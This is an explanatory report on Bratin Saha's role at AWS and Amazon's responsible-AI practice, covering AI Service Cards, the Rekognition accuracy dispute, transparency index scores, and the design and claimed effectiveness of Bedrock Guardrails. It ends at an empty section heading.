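# Bratin Saha and Amazon's Responsible AI Approach for Enterprise Generative AI

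## Who Bratin Saha is and what he said about responsible AI

Bratin Saha is a computer scientist and technology executive who ran the artificial intelligence and machine learning businesses of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, until 2024. While he was there, AWS began selling generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code on request. AWS uses the term "responsible AI" for its work on the fairness, explainability, privacy, safety, transparency and governance of AI systems.

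While Saha was at AWS, the company published its first AI Service Cards (public documents on the uses and limits of its AI services) and announced Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (filters on a model's inputs and outputs), and Amazon made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Saha spoke about responsible AI only briefly, mostly at re:Invent, the yearly AWS conference in Las Vegas. His colleagues stated much of AWS's position on it.

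### Career

Saha studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology and earned a doctorate in it at Yale, according to The Conference Board's *Bratin Saha, Ph.D*. He then worked at the chip makers Intel and Nvidia. The Org's *Bratin Saha*, a third-party career profile, lists his Amazon dates as 2018 to 2024. It also lists functional safety for self-driving vehicles as part of his work at Nvidia. Functional safety engineering aims to keep a machine from doing harm when part of it fails. According to CRN's *AWS’ AI And GenAI Leader Leaves For DigitalOcean As New CTO*, he helped build two of AWS's main generative AI products, Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Q.

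On 17 June 2024 DigitalOcean (2024), a cloud provider for startups and growing technology businesses, announced that Saha had joined as chief product and technology officer. It gave his AWS title as vice president and general manager of AI, machine learning and data infrastructure, and said he had helped build a generative AI business with annual recurring revenue in the billions of dollars, though this is a new employer's description of its own executive. DigitalOcean's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), a notice to US securities regulators, disclosed that he had resigned "to pursue other opportunities", effective 26 November 2025, and without any disagreement over the company's operations or policies. Vinay Kumar, a founding member of Oracle's cloud business, succeeded him, according to StorageNewsletter's *DigitalOcean Appoints Vinay Kumar as Chief Product and Technology Officer* (2026).

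### Three layers

In a re:Invent 2022 interview, Futurum Group's *The Six Five On the Road with Bratin Saha from AWS*, Saha explained what AWS sold by sorting its customers into three groups, based on how much of the work they wanted to do themselves. Some want to build everything, including their own machine learning infrastructure, and AWS gives them hardware and software to build on. Most want to build models but not the infrastructure, and AWS offers them Amazon SageMaker, a service for building, training and running their own machine learning models. The rest don't want to build models at all. Their software calls finished AI services such as Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Amazon Textract, which pulls names and figures out of documents.

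Generative AI changed this stack. It runs on foundation models, which developers train once on large amounts of data and then reuse or adapt for many tasks. Saha said the best models had about 300 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) in 2019 and more than 500 billion in 2022. He said customers did not want to build these models themselves, and in 2023 AWS launched Amazon Bedrock, which gives them access to foundation models from Amazon and other developers. In a late 2023 interview, SiliconANGLE's *Unveiling AWS’ AI frontier*, Saha placed SageMaker with the chips at the base of the stack, Bedrock above them, and finished applications such as Amazon Q, an assistant for employees and developers, at the top.

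The layer a company uses determines how much of the responsible AI work it can do itself. A company that trains its own model chooses the data and can test the model on the people it will serve, while one that calls a finished service sees only an interface and depends on AWS to disclose how well the model works and for whom. Saha did not put it in those terms, but the transparency documents he announced in 2022 covered finished AI services, where customers can see the least.

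### What he said at re:Invent 2022

That announcement came in his session "Innovate with AI/ML to transform your business", where he made his fullest known statement on responsible AI. Amazon Science's *AWS VP Bratin Saha* lists the six trends that, in his view, were driving machine learning: more sophisticated models, more varied data, the standardisation of tools and infrastructure (which he called industrialisation), the automation of specific business tasks, responsible AI, and wider access to tools and skills. In the recording that AWS published, responsible AI takes up a little over three minutes of a session that lasted about 66 minutes, including guest speakers.

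After a sentence of introduction Saha turned to the market. Citing the research firm IDC, he said that worldwide spending on AI would pass $200 billion by 2025, and that more than half of executives expected AI to transform their organisations within three years. With that growth, he went on, "comes the realization that we must use it responsibly". He then explained what responsible use meant at AWS. VentureBeat (2022) reported three attributes, namely fairness, explainability and governance, but Saha named six:

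- **Fairness:** the system must "operate equally for all users regardless of race, religion, gender, and other factors".
- **Explainability:** people must be able to understand how the system operates.
- **Robustness:** some mechanism must ensure that the system works reliably.
- **Privacy and security:** Saha offered no definition and called this "always job number one at AWS".
- **Governance:** there must be mechanisms to make sure that people follow responsible AI practices.
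- **Transparency:** openness increases customers' trust and lets them make informed decisions about how to use a system.

These definitions leave a good deal open. A speech recogniser could "operate equally" by running the same model for every caller, or by making no more mistakes with one accent than with another, and a system can easily pass the first test while failing the second. Saha gave no measure to show which he meant. His wording also covers only users and customers, but Amazon Rekognition, which analyses images, affects the people in the pictures, who may be neither. A leadership talk is hardly the place for a technical standard, though, so it is fairer to judge the list by whether the documents and tools behind it are more exact.

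Two announcements followed. The first was the AI Service Cards, initially for Rekognition, Textract and Transcribe, and the second was a free public course on fairness and bias mitigation, with more than nine hours of tutorials on why bias happens in practice and how developers can reduce it. Saha presented the course as the "people-centric" side of the work, alongside building the services responsibly. He closed by telling the audience to "make responsible AI an integral part of everything you do".

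He did little of that integrating on stage. About eleven minutes before he reached responsible AI, he had announced a Transcribe feature that monitors customer calls as they happen. It detects raised voices, long silences and repeated requests for a manager, then alerts a supervisor. Saha did not discuss whether the software judges every caller's voice equally well, which is a question of fairness as he defined it. He also did not apply the six dimensions to Analyze Lending, a new Textract feature that sorts and reads mortgage paperwork. Analyze Lending flags some pages, such as unsigned forms, for a human underwriter, but he described this as a way to make automation easier.

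Standardised tooling was the other theme that might have led Saha to governance, and he had been promoting it for longer. In TWIML's December 2021 podcast *re:Invent Roundup 2021 with Bratin Saha* (2021), he discussed industrialisation as a part of MLOps, the practice of building and running machine learning models as routine operations. A year later, in a session reported by VentureBeat, he argued that industrialisation let organisations automate development and made the results more reliable, and he said that Amazon was now training its most complex Alexa speech models on SageMaker. He gave Futurum Group's interviewers the example of the drug maker AstraZeneca, which had cut its lead time for machine learning from three months to one day. A company whose teams all use the same tools can presumably inspect all their models in the same way, which would make governance easier. But in these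 accounts Saha stressed speed and reliability, and at most implied a benefit for oversight.

### From a trend to a buyer's consideration

At re:Invent 2023 Saha gave a talk titled "Innovate faster with generative AI", which Pluralsight's *AWS re:Invent 2023* places on the Wednesday of the conference. AWS summarises the talk as five considerations for companies that want to build and scale generative AI applications: flexibility in the choice of models, using their own data to stand out, integrating responsible AI, fast infrastructure and ready-to-use applications. The summary is a paraphrase and doesn't show how Saha argued the point or how long he spent on it. Responsible AI, presented in 2022 as a trend across the field, was now one of the things a business should weigh when it builds an application, alongside infrastructure and data. In an October 2023 interview, SiliconANGLE's *Generative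 AI and evolving enterprise needs*, Saha had likewise treated bias and toxicity as part of getting a customer's data architecture right.

Amazon's idea of what responsible AI covered was also shifting. In a company statement of late July 2023, Amazon listed six factors it considers when developing its own generative AI services: accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate usage, toxicity and privacy. Only fairness and privacy also appear by name in Saha's 2022 list. Explainability, governance and transparency are absent from the later list, while copyright, hate speech and requests for things like medical diagnoses are new. The lists had different purposes, so these differences do not prove that AWS had dropped anything. They mostly reflect the technology, because a model that writes freely can produce offensive text, a risk that does not arise with software that reads invoices.

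Amazon said it dealt with these factors in the training data, the models and the software that screens prompts and outputs. One of its examples was CodeWhisperer, the coding assistant that Saha had opened to all developers during his 2022 talk. When necessary, CodeWhisperer shows the licence for the code it suggests and links to the original source, so the developer can decide whether to use the code and whom to credit.

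### Who else spoke for AWS

In his re:Invent keynote on 28 November 2023, Adam Selipsky, then the chief executive of AWS, called for technology companies, policymakers, community groups and academics to work together to unlock the potential of generative AI while reducing its risks, according to Rediff's *AWS CEO on Responsible AI* (2023). He said he had joined the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the UK's AI Safety Summit earlier that month. Selipsky, not Saha, also announced Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock.

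Swami Sivasubramanian, Saha's senior colleague and vice president of data and AI, described the business in much the same layers. He called AWS unique in TechRadar's *This truly is a golden era* because "we innovate on every layer of the stack". On responsible AI, he discussed policy more than Saha did. As governments prepared to act against deepfakes, he said in Ten News' *AWS GenAI models safe from harmful, bias content* that Amazon was constantly monitoring its models for toxicity and bias and had been engaging with policymakers.

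Diya Wynn led the AWS responsible AI practice, which helps clients get the tools and knowledge to build fair, unbiased systems. In Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023), she said that the excitement around ChatGPT had drawn people's attention to the subject. She was still speaking for AWS at re:Invent 2025, and explained in MENA Tech's *Responsible AI is everybody’s job* why responsibility and innovation are compatible.

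Of the speakers, the computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleague Peter Hallinan said the most about the difficulties. AWS says their re:Invent 2023 session covered how much harder it is to define and enforce responsible practices for generative models than for earlier kinds of AI. Saha had presented his six dimensions a year earlier without any such warning. Kearns and Hallinan recommended defining each use case narrowly, taking a risk-based approach and involving the people with a stake in the result. A narrow definition makes a model easier to test. An engineer can check a model that reads pay slips against the pay slips, but a model that will write anything has no right answers to check against until somebody decides what it is for.

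AWS argued in *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation* that any regulation should start by distinguishing high-risk uses of AI from the rest. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the company's practices for frontier AI (the most capable models), including model evaluation, risk assessment and vulnerability reporting. Both are corporate statements, and nothing ties their wording to Saha.

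### Responsibility as a condition of business

Judging by his talks, Saha believed that responsibility is built into a product by the company that makes it, and that businesses will not adopt AI widely without it. He opened the 2022 passage by saying that none of the innovation he had just described would be possible "unless we knew how to use machine learning in a responsible way". This is a commercial argument, since a company will put AI into insurance claims or call centres only if it trusts the system, which gives vendors a reason to supply tests, documents and controls. One advantage of this approach is that a safeguard AWS builds into a service can reach many customers without waiting for a law. By AWS's count, more than 100,000 customers were using its machine learning services in 2022.

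However, the incentive is only as strong as the customer's interest. Saha told Futurum Group's interviewers that 90% of the AWS roadmap was based on what customers asked for. A lender that buys document processing will ask about accuracy and privacy, because errors and leaks cost it money. It has less reason to ask on behalf of an applicant whose papers the software misreads, unless a regulator or a court gives it one. In his 2022 remarks on responsible AI, Saha did not say what AWS should do when the more responsible design is slower, more expensive or harder to sell.

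Saha has made no known public statements about AI regulation or about severe or catastrophic risks from AI, and none about AI safety since leaving AWS. When he joined DigitalOcean, he spoke of using generative AI to make it "the simplest and most productive platform" for developers. Product executives have many reasons to speak publicly only about products, so his silence is not evidence of what he thinks about these other topics.

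## AI Service Cards and what they disclose

On 30 November 2022, AWS (2022) published the first three AI Service Cards, which Saha announced at re:Invent. They cover face matching in Rekognition, the reading of identity documents by Textract's AnalyzeID feature, and batch transcription of US English in Transcribe.

In the launch post on AWS's machine learning blog, Vasi Philomin, an AWS vice president, and Peter Hallinan promised customers "a single place to find information" about a service. Each card has four parts:

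- the basic concepts behind the service
- its intended uses and limitations
- the design choices that bear on responsible AI, with example test results
- advice on deployment and performance

The Transcribe card, for example, covers general vocabulary in US English. A company transcribing a neuroscience conference should add its own list of scientific terms. Philomin and Hallinan called the test results "just a starting point" and told customers to run tests on their own data.

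AI Service Cards have a precedent in "model cards", which record a model's uses, biases and performance. Researchers including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, both then at Google, proposed model cards in 2018, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Transparency for AI as a Service*.

At the same conference, AWS also launched SageMaker Model Cards, a tool customers use to document models they have built themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces AI Service Cards to improve responsible use of AI* (2022), the tool automatically fills in details such as the input datasets and training results, and the customer answers a questionnaire about performance goals, bias and risk. A bank would write a Model Card for a fraud detector it trained itself, and read AWS's Service Card if it used Rekognition to check customers' faces. Neither document changes how a model behaves. Barking Iguana's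 *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a study guide for an AWS exam, suggests citing a Service Card as evidence in a risk assessment or a purchasing review.

### The dispute over Rekognition

Face matching was the most contentious of the first three subjects because Amazon had already been in a public dispute over Rekognition's accuracy. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) summarises the research behind the dispute. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three had reduced their disparities considerably, but Amazon and Kairos showed disparities about as large as the others had shown in 2017.

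The study tested how well Rekognition identified a person's gender and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. It also allowed a rough test of whether public criticism works, since three of the five companies studied had already faced it. The result is consistent with criticism working, but five companies are too few to prove it.

Amazon contested the study in 2019. Matt Wood, then general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. Facial analysis estimates attributes such as gender from a single face, while facial recognition compares one face with another. Wood said the two used different technology and training data. He also criticized the researchers for not stating their confidence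 threshold, the score below which a user discards an answer. Amazon added that the findings did not match its own extensive testing and that Rekognition was on its fourth significant version, according to the excerpt of its reply in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's first objection is right that a system's mistakes about gender don't reveal how often it confuses one woman with another. But AWS also offered facial analysis to customers, so the errors mattered in their own right. The threshold objection is a weaker defence, because a threshold protects people only if customers use it, and police could ignore Amazon's advice. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* reports that Amazon advised police to accept no match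 below 99% confidence and to treat a match as one piece of evidence among several.

In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, Amazon issued a moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software. It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI service cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations*. The ban covers police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations. AWS put it in its service terms, so it is binding on customers rather than advisory.

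### Inside the Rekognition card

AWS's *Rekognition face matching* card describes the service as of 30 October 2024. The software finds the face in each image, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a "face vector", a mathematical representation of the face. It then compares two vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. A customer can compare one face with another or search a collection for a match.

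The customer, not Rekognition, decides whether two faces match, usually by choosing a threshold score. AWS's examples are a high threshold of 95 for verifying identity and a threshold of 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more genuine ones. The card therefore reports both the true match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the true non-match rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that score below it.

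iBeta, a laboratory accredited by the US standards agency NIST, measured both rates at a threshold of 95 for six groups defined by skin tone and gender. The lowest true match rate in any group was 99.97185%, and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. So even in the worst-scoring group, the system wrongly rejected about 28 of every 100,000 genuine pairs and wrongly accepted about 1.2 of every million false ones.

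This is much more exact than Saha's definition of fairness because it gives a measure and a result. The result is for the worst of the six groups, so the system worked at least as well for the other five. An average could have hidden poor performance for one group.

The test was easy, though, because iBeta used sharp, well-lit photographs with nothing covering the face. AWS warns that a doorway camera, with its poorer light and lower resolution, will probably produce different error rates from a phone, but it gives no figures for images from such cameras or for the lower threshold it suggests for video. The card also omits the number of people in the test, the date of the test and the name of the worst-scoring group. AWS says it routinely tests across age groups as well, but publishes no results by age.

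Small error rates also add up in large searches. AWS says a collection for identity verification may hold millions of people. If the worst group's error rate held, searching for one face among a million strangers would produce 1.2 false matches on average. AWS warns that larger collections need more care, but customers have to calculate the expected number of false matches themselves.

The figures cannot settle the 2019 dispute either, because they measure face matching and the study examined gender identification. By Amazon's own argument, results for one tool don't show how well the other performs.

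Much of the card concerns the customer's responsibilities. AWS tells customers to choose a threshold using labelled examples from their own application, apply the same image policies to every demographic group, and retest periodically. It also tells them to consider disclosing that they use face recognition, and to include human review where appropriate if a decision affects someone's rights or access to essential services. Human review may help less than expected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on hard cases, which a human reviewer may also get wrong.

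### A card for a generative model

A model that writes text is harder to document than one that matches faces, because face matching has right answers and its accuracy is easy to express as a percentage. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, an AWS card dated 2 December 2025, covers a model that takes text, images and video and produces text. The model belongs to Nova, the family that followed Titan.

AWS discloses little about training data in the card. It lists the sources in one sentence as "licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate". A publisher can't tell from this whether Amazon used its articles, nor can a hospital tell how much medical text the model was trained on.

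A longer summary of the training data is available through the card. The EU's AI Act requires such summaries from developers of general-purpose models. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, graded Amazon's summary in August 2026, giving it a C+ for transparency (72%) and a C+ for usefulness (62%). The assessors noted that the summary mostly followed the official template but did not list the large public datasets Amazon had used and described other data too generally.

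The card has more to offer on evaluation. AWS reports three results from its own private sets of prompts:

| What the prompts try to elicit | Number of prompts | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, such as on self-harm or animal abuse | 6,400 | over 98% |
| Toxic content, such as insults or hate symbols | 8,500 | over 95% |
| Biased answers, such as stereotypes | 1,400 | 95.8% |

The last result means the model did not respond safely to about 60 prompts. AWS does not publish the prompts or define a safe response, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge whether an easy test raised the score.

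The bias test also differs from the fairness test for Rekognition because it measures whether the model avoids producing stereotypes when someone tries to provoke them. The card includes no comparison between groups of users. Testing whether the model answers questions equally well for people who write in different dialects would be closer to what Saha meant by fairness in 2022.

For some other qualities, AWS describes the test but omits the result. It measures robustness by rewording each prompt in several ways and counting the model as correct only if it gets every version right, a demanding standard for which the card gives no score. AWS also says that outside firms and academics have tried to make its models fail (red teaming), without naming the testers or reporting what they found. AWS discloses more about practical limits. It says that the model supports over 200 languages but that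 its built-in guardrails are intended for only 15, and that customers can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may be a problem for anyone who needs to audit it.

As with Rekognition, the customer has to do the final testing. AWS says customers should define what counts as an effective answer, because they know best which prompts their users will write. That is reasonable advice for a model with so many uses, but it means a company with no testing staff can learn little from the card about whether the model suits its purpose.

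### How outsiders received the cards

Most early comments on the cards were favourable. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at Gartner, told VentureBeat that they were "very good first steps", though she said Amazon had in the past "denied responsible AI" and fallen behind Microsoft and Google. She saw the cards as part of Amazon's competition with Microsoft and said the company had realised that without transparency "they won't be competitive". Saha makes a similar commercial case for responsibility.

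Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist at Fiddler AI, which monitors machine learning models, called the launch "a step in the right direction" and linked it to earlier work on documenting data and models. Writing for SiliconANGLE, the analyst Zeus Kerravala said the cards would show customers some of the work AWS did out of their sight. Analytics India Magazine was more sceptical. It recalled that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool biased against women, and wondered whether the company would one day sell such a tool with a warning card and hope that customers "figure it out in the end".

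Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania professor who is also an Amazon Scholar and so not an outsider, said the cards followed privacy and fairness audits of the company's software. He considered the commitment to continue and expand the work the most important part of the launch.

AWS has expanded its collection of AI Service Cards to at least 12. It added five in December 2024, for Nova Reel, Nova Canvas, Titan Image Generator, Titan Text Embeddings and a group of Nova text models that share a card. Others include *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* and cards for Nova 2 Lite and Nova Act, a tool that carries out tasks from written instructions. AWS has updated existing cards less regularly. In July 2026, *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* still described the release of 7 November 2022. This may only be because the service hasn't changed, but customers'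 documents and expectations probably have.

### Amazon in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The early comments came at the launch, when none of the three cards covered a generative model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is a more systematic measure of Amazon's openness about such models. It covers everything a company discloses about its main model, not just the cards.

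*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Two researchers independently scored each company using public information, and the companies could contest the results. For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues kept the questions but asked companies to submit their own answers, which could include previously unpublished information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues rewrote most of the questions for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

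| Edition | Amazon model | Amazon's score | Average score | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Titan Text | 12 | 37 | last of 10 |
| May 2024 | Titan Text Express | 41 | 58 | second lowest of 14 |
| December 2025 | Nova Premier | 39 | 41 | top half of 13 |

In 2023 Amazon earned no points on the 32 questions about data, labour, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Its overall score more than tripled the next year, partly because the new method let companies disclose more. Its score rose most on questions about the model's capabilities and the rules for using it. It gained no points on questions about training data, computing power or the model's effects on society.

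The small fall in Amazon's score in 2025 does not show that the company became more secretive. Only nine questions stayed the same and several became stricter, and the average for all companies fell by 17 points. The index also gives every question equal weight, so publishing terms of use counts as much as revealing the size of the training data. It measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are.

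Amazon earned three of the 20 points for training data in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. When the researchers asked how much data it had used, Amazon instead gave the amount of text its models can accept at once. It mentioned a licensing deal with *The New York Times* but did not say whether it had others, and it declined to name its web crawler or explain how site owners could opt out.

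Amazon did far better on what a customer needs to run the model. Wan and colleagues gave it all five points for measures that reduce risk after release, which include documentation for responsible use. Amazon also named the outside parties it hires to evaluate risks. But it earned no points for disclosing basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, or the model's impact, such as the number of people using it. Four companies earned the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at launch, but Amazon did not.

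This pattern fits Saha's account of AWS as a company that builds what customers ask for. Customers need instructions and safeguards, and few will ask who labelled the training data. But companies that sell to businesses can disclose more. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, and they averaged 78 points, twice Amazon's score. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences this large come mostly from the companies' own choices.

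## Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock and the safety figures Amazon gives

In October 2023, a month before AWS announced Guardrails, Saha told SiliconANGLE's John Furrier that companies that use Bedrock to fine-tune a foundation model, or train it further on their own data, each get their "own private copy of the model". Their data "doesn't get into the base model", he said. He also said that bias, toxicity and other problems in handling data needed "to be eradicated".

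The claim about data is specific enough to compare with what AWS now promises. Eradicating bias and toxicity is much harder. Guardrails, the main tool AWS sells for filtering harmful content, reduces toxicity but does not eliminate it, and it has no filter for bias.

### What happens to a customer's data

AWS still makes the promise Saha described. In *Amazon Bedrock Security and Privacy*, it says that fine-tuning uses a private copy of the model, and that AWS neither shares the customer's data with the model's developer nor uses it to improve the base model. It adds in *Encryption of custom models* that Bedrock doesn't keep the training data once the job ends. Customers can't inspect the base model to check AWS's assurances.

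AWS warns that a fine-tuned model may repeat some of its training data in its answers, so even a private copy can leak confidential information. If a bank fine-tuned a model on customers' letters and used it in a public chatbot, a stranger might see a line from one of them. AWS advises customers to remove confidential material before training. A customer who forgets has to delete the model, clean the data and train a new one.

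Saha was talking about training data. AWS has separate rules for prompts and outputs, and these caused a dispute in June 2026. Customers who wanted Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to agree to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic set this condition on every platform, saying it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack. The developers of earlier models on Bedrock had never seen such data.

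Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that companies valued Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between them and the model developers. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, he wrote that "the broker is now a passthrough". He also complained that AWS had promoted the models loudly but barely mentioned the setting that blocks data sharing. A German user on Reddit called the change "a deal breaker", though another commenter pointed out that Anthropic would use the data for safety checks, not training. Three days after the launch, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive.

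AWS has since changed the terms. *Data retention* requires customers who use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 to let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and possibly review them, but AWS doesn't pass them to Anthropic. Bedrock refuses requests to these models from accounts set to retain nothing. Some large customers may qualify for an exemption.

None of this contradicts what Saha said about fine-tuning. But AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* makes the broader claim that Bedrock doesn't store prompts or outputs, which is no longer true for the Fable models. AWS also advertises that it "never" shares prompts or outputs with model providers, which is hard to reconcile with the terms it offered in June.

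### How a request passes through Guardrails

A guardrail sits between an application and a model, and checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. AWS built the product up in stages:

| Date | What AWS added |
|---|---|
| November 2023 (preview) | Denied topics, and content filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence |
| April 2024 (general release) | Filters for misconduct, prompt attacks, personal data and banned words, in English only |
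| July 2024 | Checks of answers against a source, and use with models hosted outside AWS |
| March 2025 | General release of content filters for images |
| June 2025 | An optional Standard tier covering more than 60 languages |

AWS has also added automated reasoning checks, which were still in preview in mid-2025.

AWS's usual example is a bank whose assistant must not give investment advice. A developer creates a denied topic by naming it and describing it in plain language. The sample definition in AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases* covers questions, guidance and recommendations about managing or allocating money to earn returns or reach "specific financial objectives". The developer also sets the strength of each content filter, lists any banned words, chooses which personal details to block or mask, and writes the message users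 see when the guardrail blocks a request.

Suppose a bank customer asks whether to move her savings into a technology fund. The bank's application sends the question to Bedrock with the guardrail's ID and version number. The topic filter should detect a request for investment advice. If it does, the customer sees the bank's prepared message instead of an answer.

If she instead gives her name and asks what interest her account pays, the topic filter should let the question through. The guardrail can replace her name with a neutral tag before the question reaches the model. The guardrail also checks the model's draft answer. If the draft includes a tip about shares, the topic filter should catch it. If the bank has supplied its current rate sheet, the grounding check compares the answer with the sheet and can block a rate that the model made up.

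Automated reasoning checks test an answer against logical rules instead of a source text. The bank uploads a document, such as its overdraft conditions, and Bedrock turns it into formal logic, which the bank's staff test and correct. Bedrock then checks whether an answer about overdrafts is consistent with the rules. According to Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, this check returns findings and does not block anything, so the bank's own software has to act on them.

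What the guardrail blocks depends on how the bank words its denied topic. Read literally, AWS's sample definition also covers a customer's question about which savings account is best for building up a house deposit, which any bank would want its assistant to answer. A narrower definition would allow that question but might also allow some real requests for investment advice. AWS can't choose the wording for the bank, because it depends on the bank's products and on what its regulator counts as advice.

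### What AWS leaves to the customer

Customers choose which safeguards to use, how strict to make them, and whether they check prompts, answers or both. They also choose between the Standard tier and the default Classic tier, which is faster but supports only English, French and Spanish. AWS offers a monitoring mode that shows what a guardrail would have blocked, and it recommends testing with safe, harmful and borderline examples.

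If the customer sets no guardrail, none of these filters runs. The model still has whatever protections its developer built in, and AWS still checks for abuse of the service. In a large company, one team can easily forget to set a guardrail. Since April 2025, companies have been able to write an access rule that rejects any request without the approved guardrail, as AWS explains in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*. Even an approved guardrail does not check the reasoning that some models write before their final answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so a company that shows this reasoning to users needs another way to check it.

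AWS makes the customer responsible for what its users type and what the model generates, under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the bank's assistant recommends a bad fund, the bank has to answer for it. This is fair when the bank wrote a poor definition, since AWS knows little about its business. It is less fair when a filter that AWS built and trained misses obvious hate speech, because the bank can adjust the filter's strictness but can't fix it.

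In June 2026 AWS released an interface for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). A developer can run a different check at each step and gets back a score between 0 and 1. According to *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the interface "doesn't block, pass, or redact content", so customers have still more to decide themselves. This suits an agent that should retry a step instead of stopping, but the scores give no protection if the developer ignores them.

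No Guardrails setting checks for bias under the definition of fairness Saha gave in 2022. The content filters can block an insult aimed at an ethnic group, but they can't detect that the bank's assistant serves some groups worse than others. A guardrail checks each exchange separately, and finding that difference requires comparing many exchanges.

### The 85% and 88% claims

When AWS made Guardrails generally available in April 2024, it said in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* that customers could block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than some foundation models on Bedrock blocked by themselves. This gain is relative to what the model already blocks. As a hypothetical example, if a model alone blocks 40 of 100 harmful requests, blocking 85% more would stop 74 and let 26 through.

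The 85% figure can apply only to models that let through at least 46% of the harmful content in AWS's test. If a model already stops 54% of that content, stopping 85% more would bring it to almost exactly 100%, and a model that stops 60% could not improve that much.

Some accounts soon omitted the comparison. BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) kept the word "more", but TechRepublic's *AWS Summit* reported that Diya Wynn of AWS said Guardrails could reduce harmful content by up to 85%. In March 2025, AWS introduced a new figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry leading safeguards* (2025), saying that customers could block up to 88% of harmful text and images. It has also written "up to 88% more" in *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* and "up to 88% accuracy" in its April 2025 announcement.

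These wordings mean different things. The table applies each to a hypothetical set of 10,000 harmful requests, assuming that the model alone would stop 4,000 of them and that "up to" figures reach their maximum.

| Claim | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 85% more than the model alone | 7,400 | 2,600 |
| 85% of harmful content | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| 88% more than the model alone | 7,520 | 2,480 |
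| 88% of harmful content | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| 88% accuracy | unknown | unknown |

The last row has no numbers because accuracy also counts harmless requests that a filter correctly lets through. If a test contained 88 harmless requests and 12 harmful ones, a filter that blocked nothing would be 88% accurate.

AWS doesn't name a test set in its April 2024 or April 2025 announcements, or on its current product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. It also doesn't say how many examples it used or which models it compared, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

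AWS gave more useful figures in June 2025, when it introduced the Standard tier in *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, but it again named no test set. In the 14 most common languages, the content filters blocked more than 78% of harmful content and had a "balanced accuracy" of more than 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful content blocked and the share of harmless content let through. If the filters blocked 78% of harmful content and the average was 88%, they let through about 98% of harmless content and wrongly blocked about 2%.

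At that detection rate, 2,200 of 10,000 harmful requests would get through, not 1,200. A 2% false alarm rate also matters, because most people who use a bank's assistant mean no harm. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the guardrail would block 78 of them and 198 harmless ones, so most of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

AWS also says the grounding check filters over 75% of made-up responses in certain tasks, so up to a quarter could get through. It says automated reasoning identifies correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy" and makes them "provably truthful". But the proof only shows that an answer agrees with the customer's rules. If the bank uploads last year's overdraft conditions, an answer that quotes last year's limit will pass. AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results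 depend on how well the customer defines its policy.

### An independent comparison

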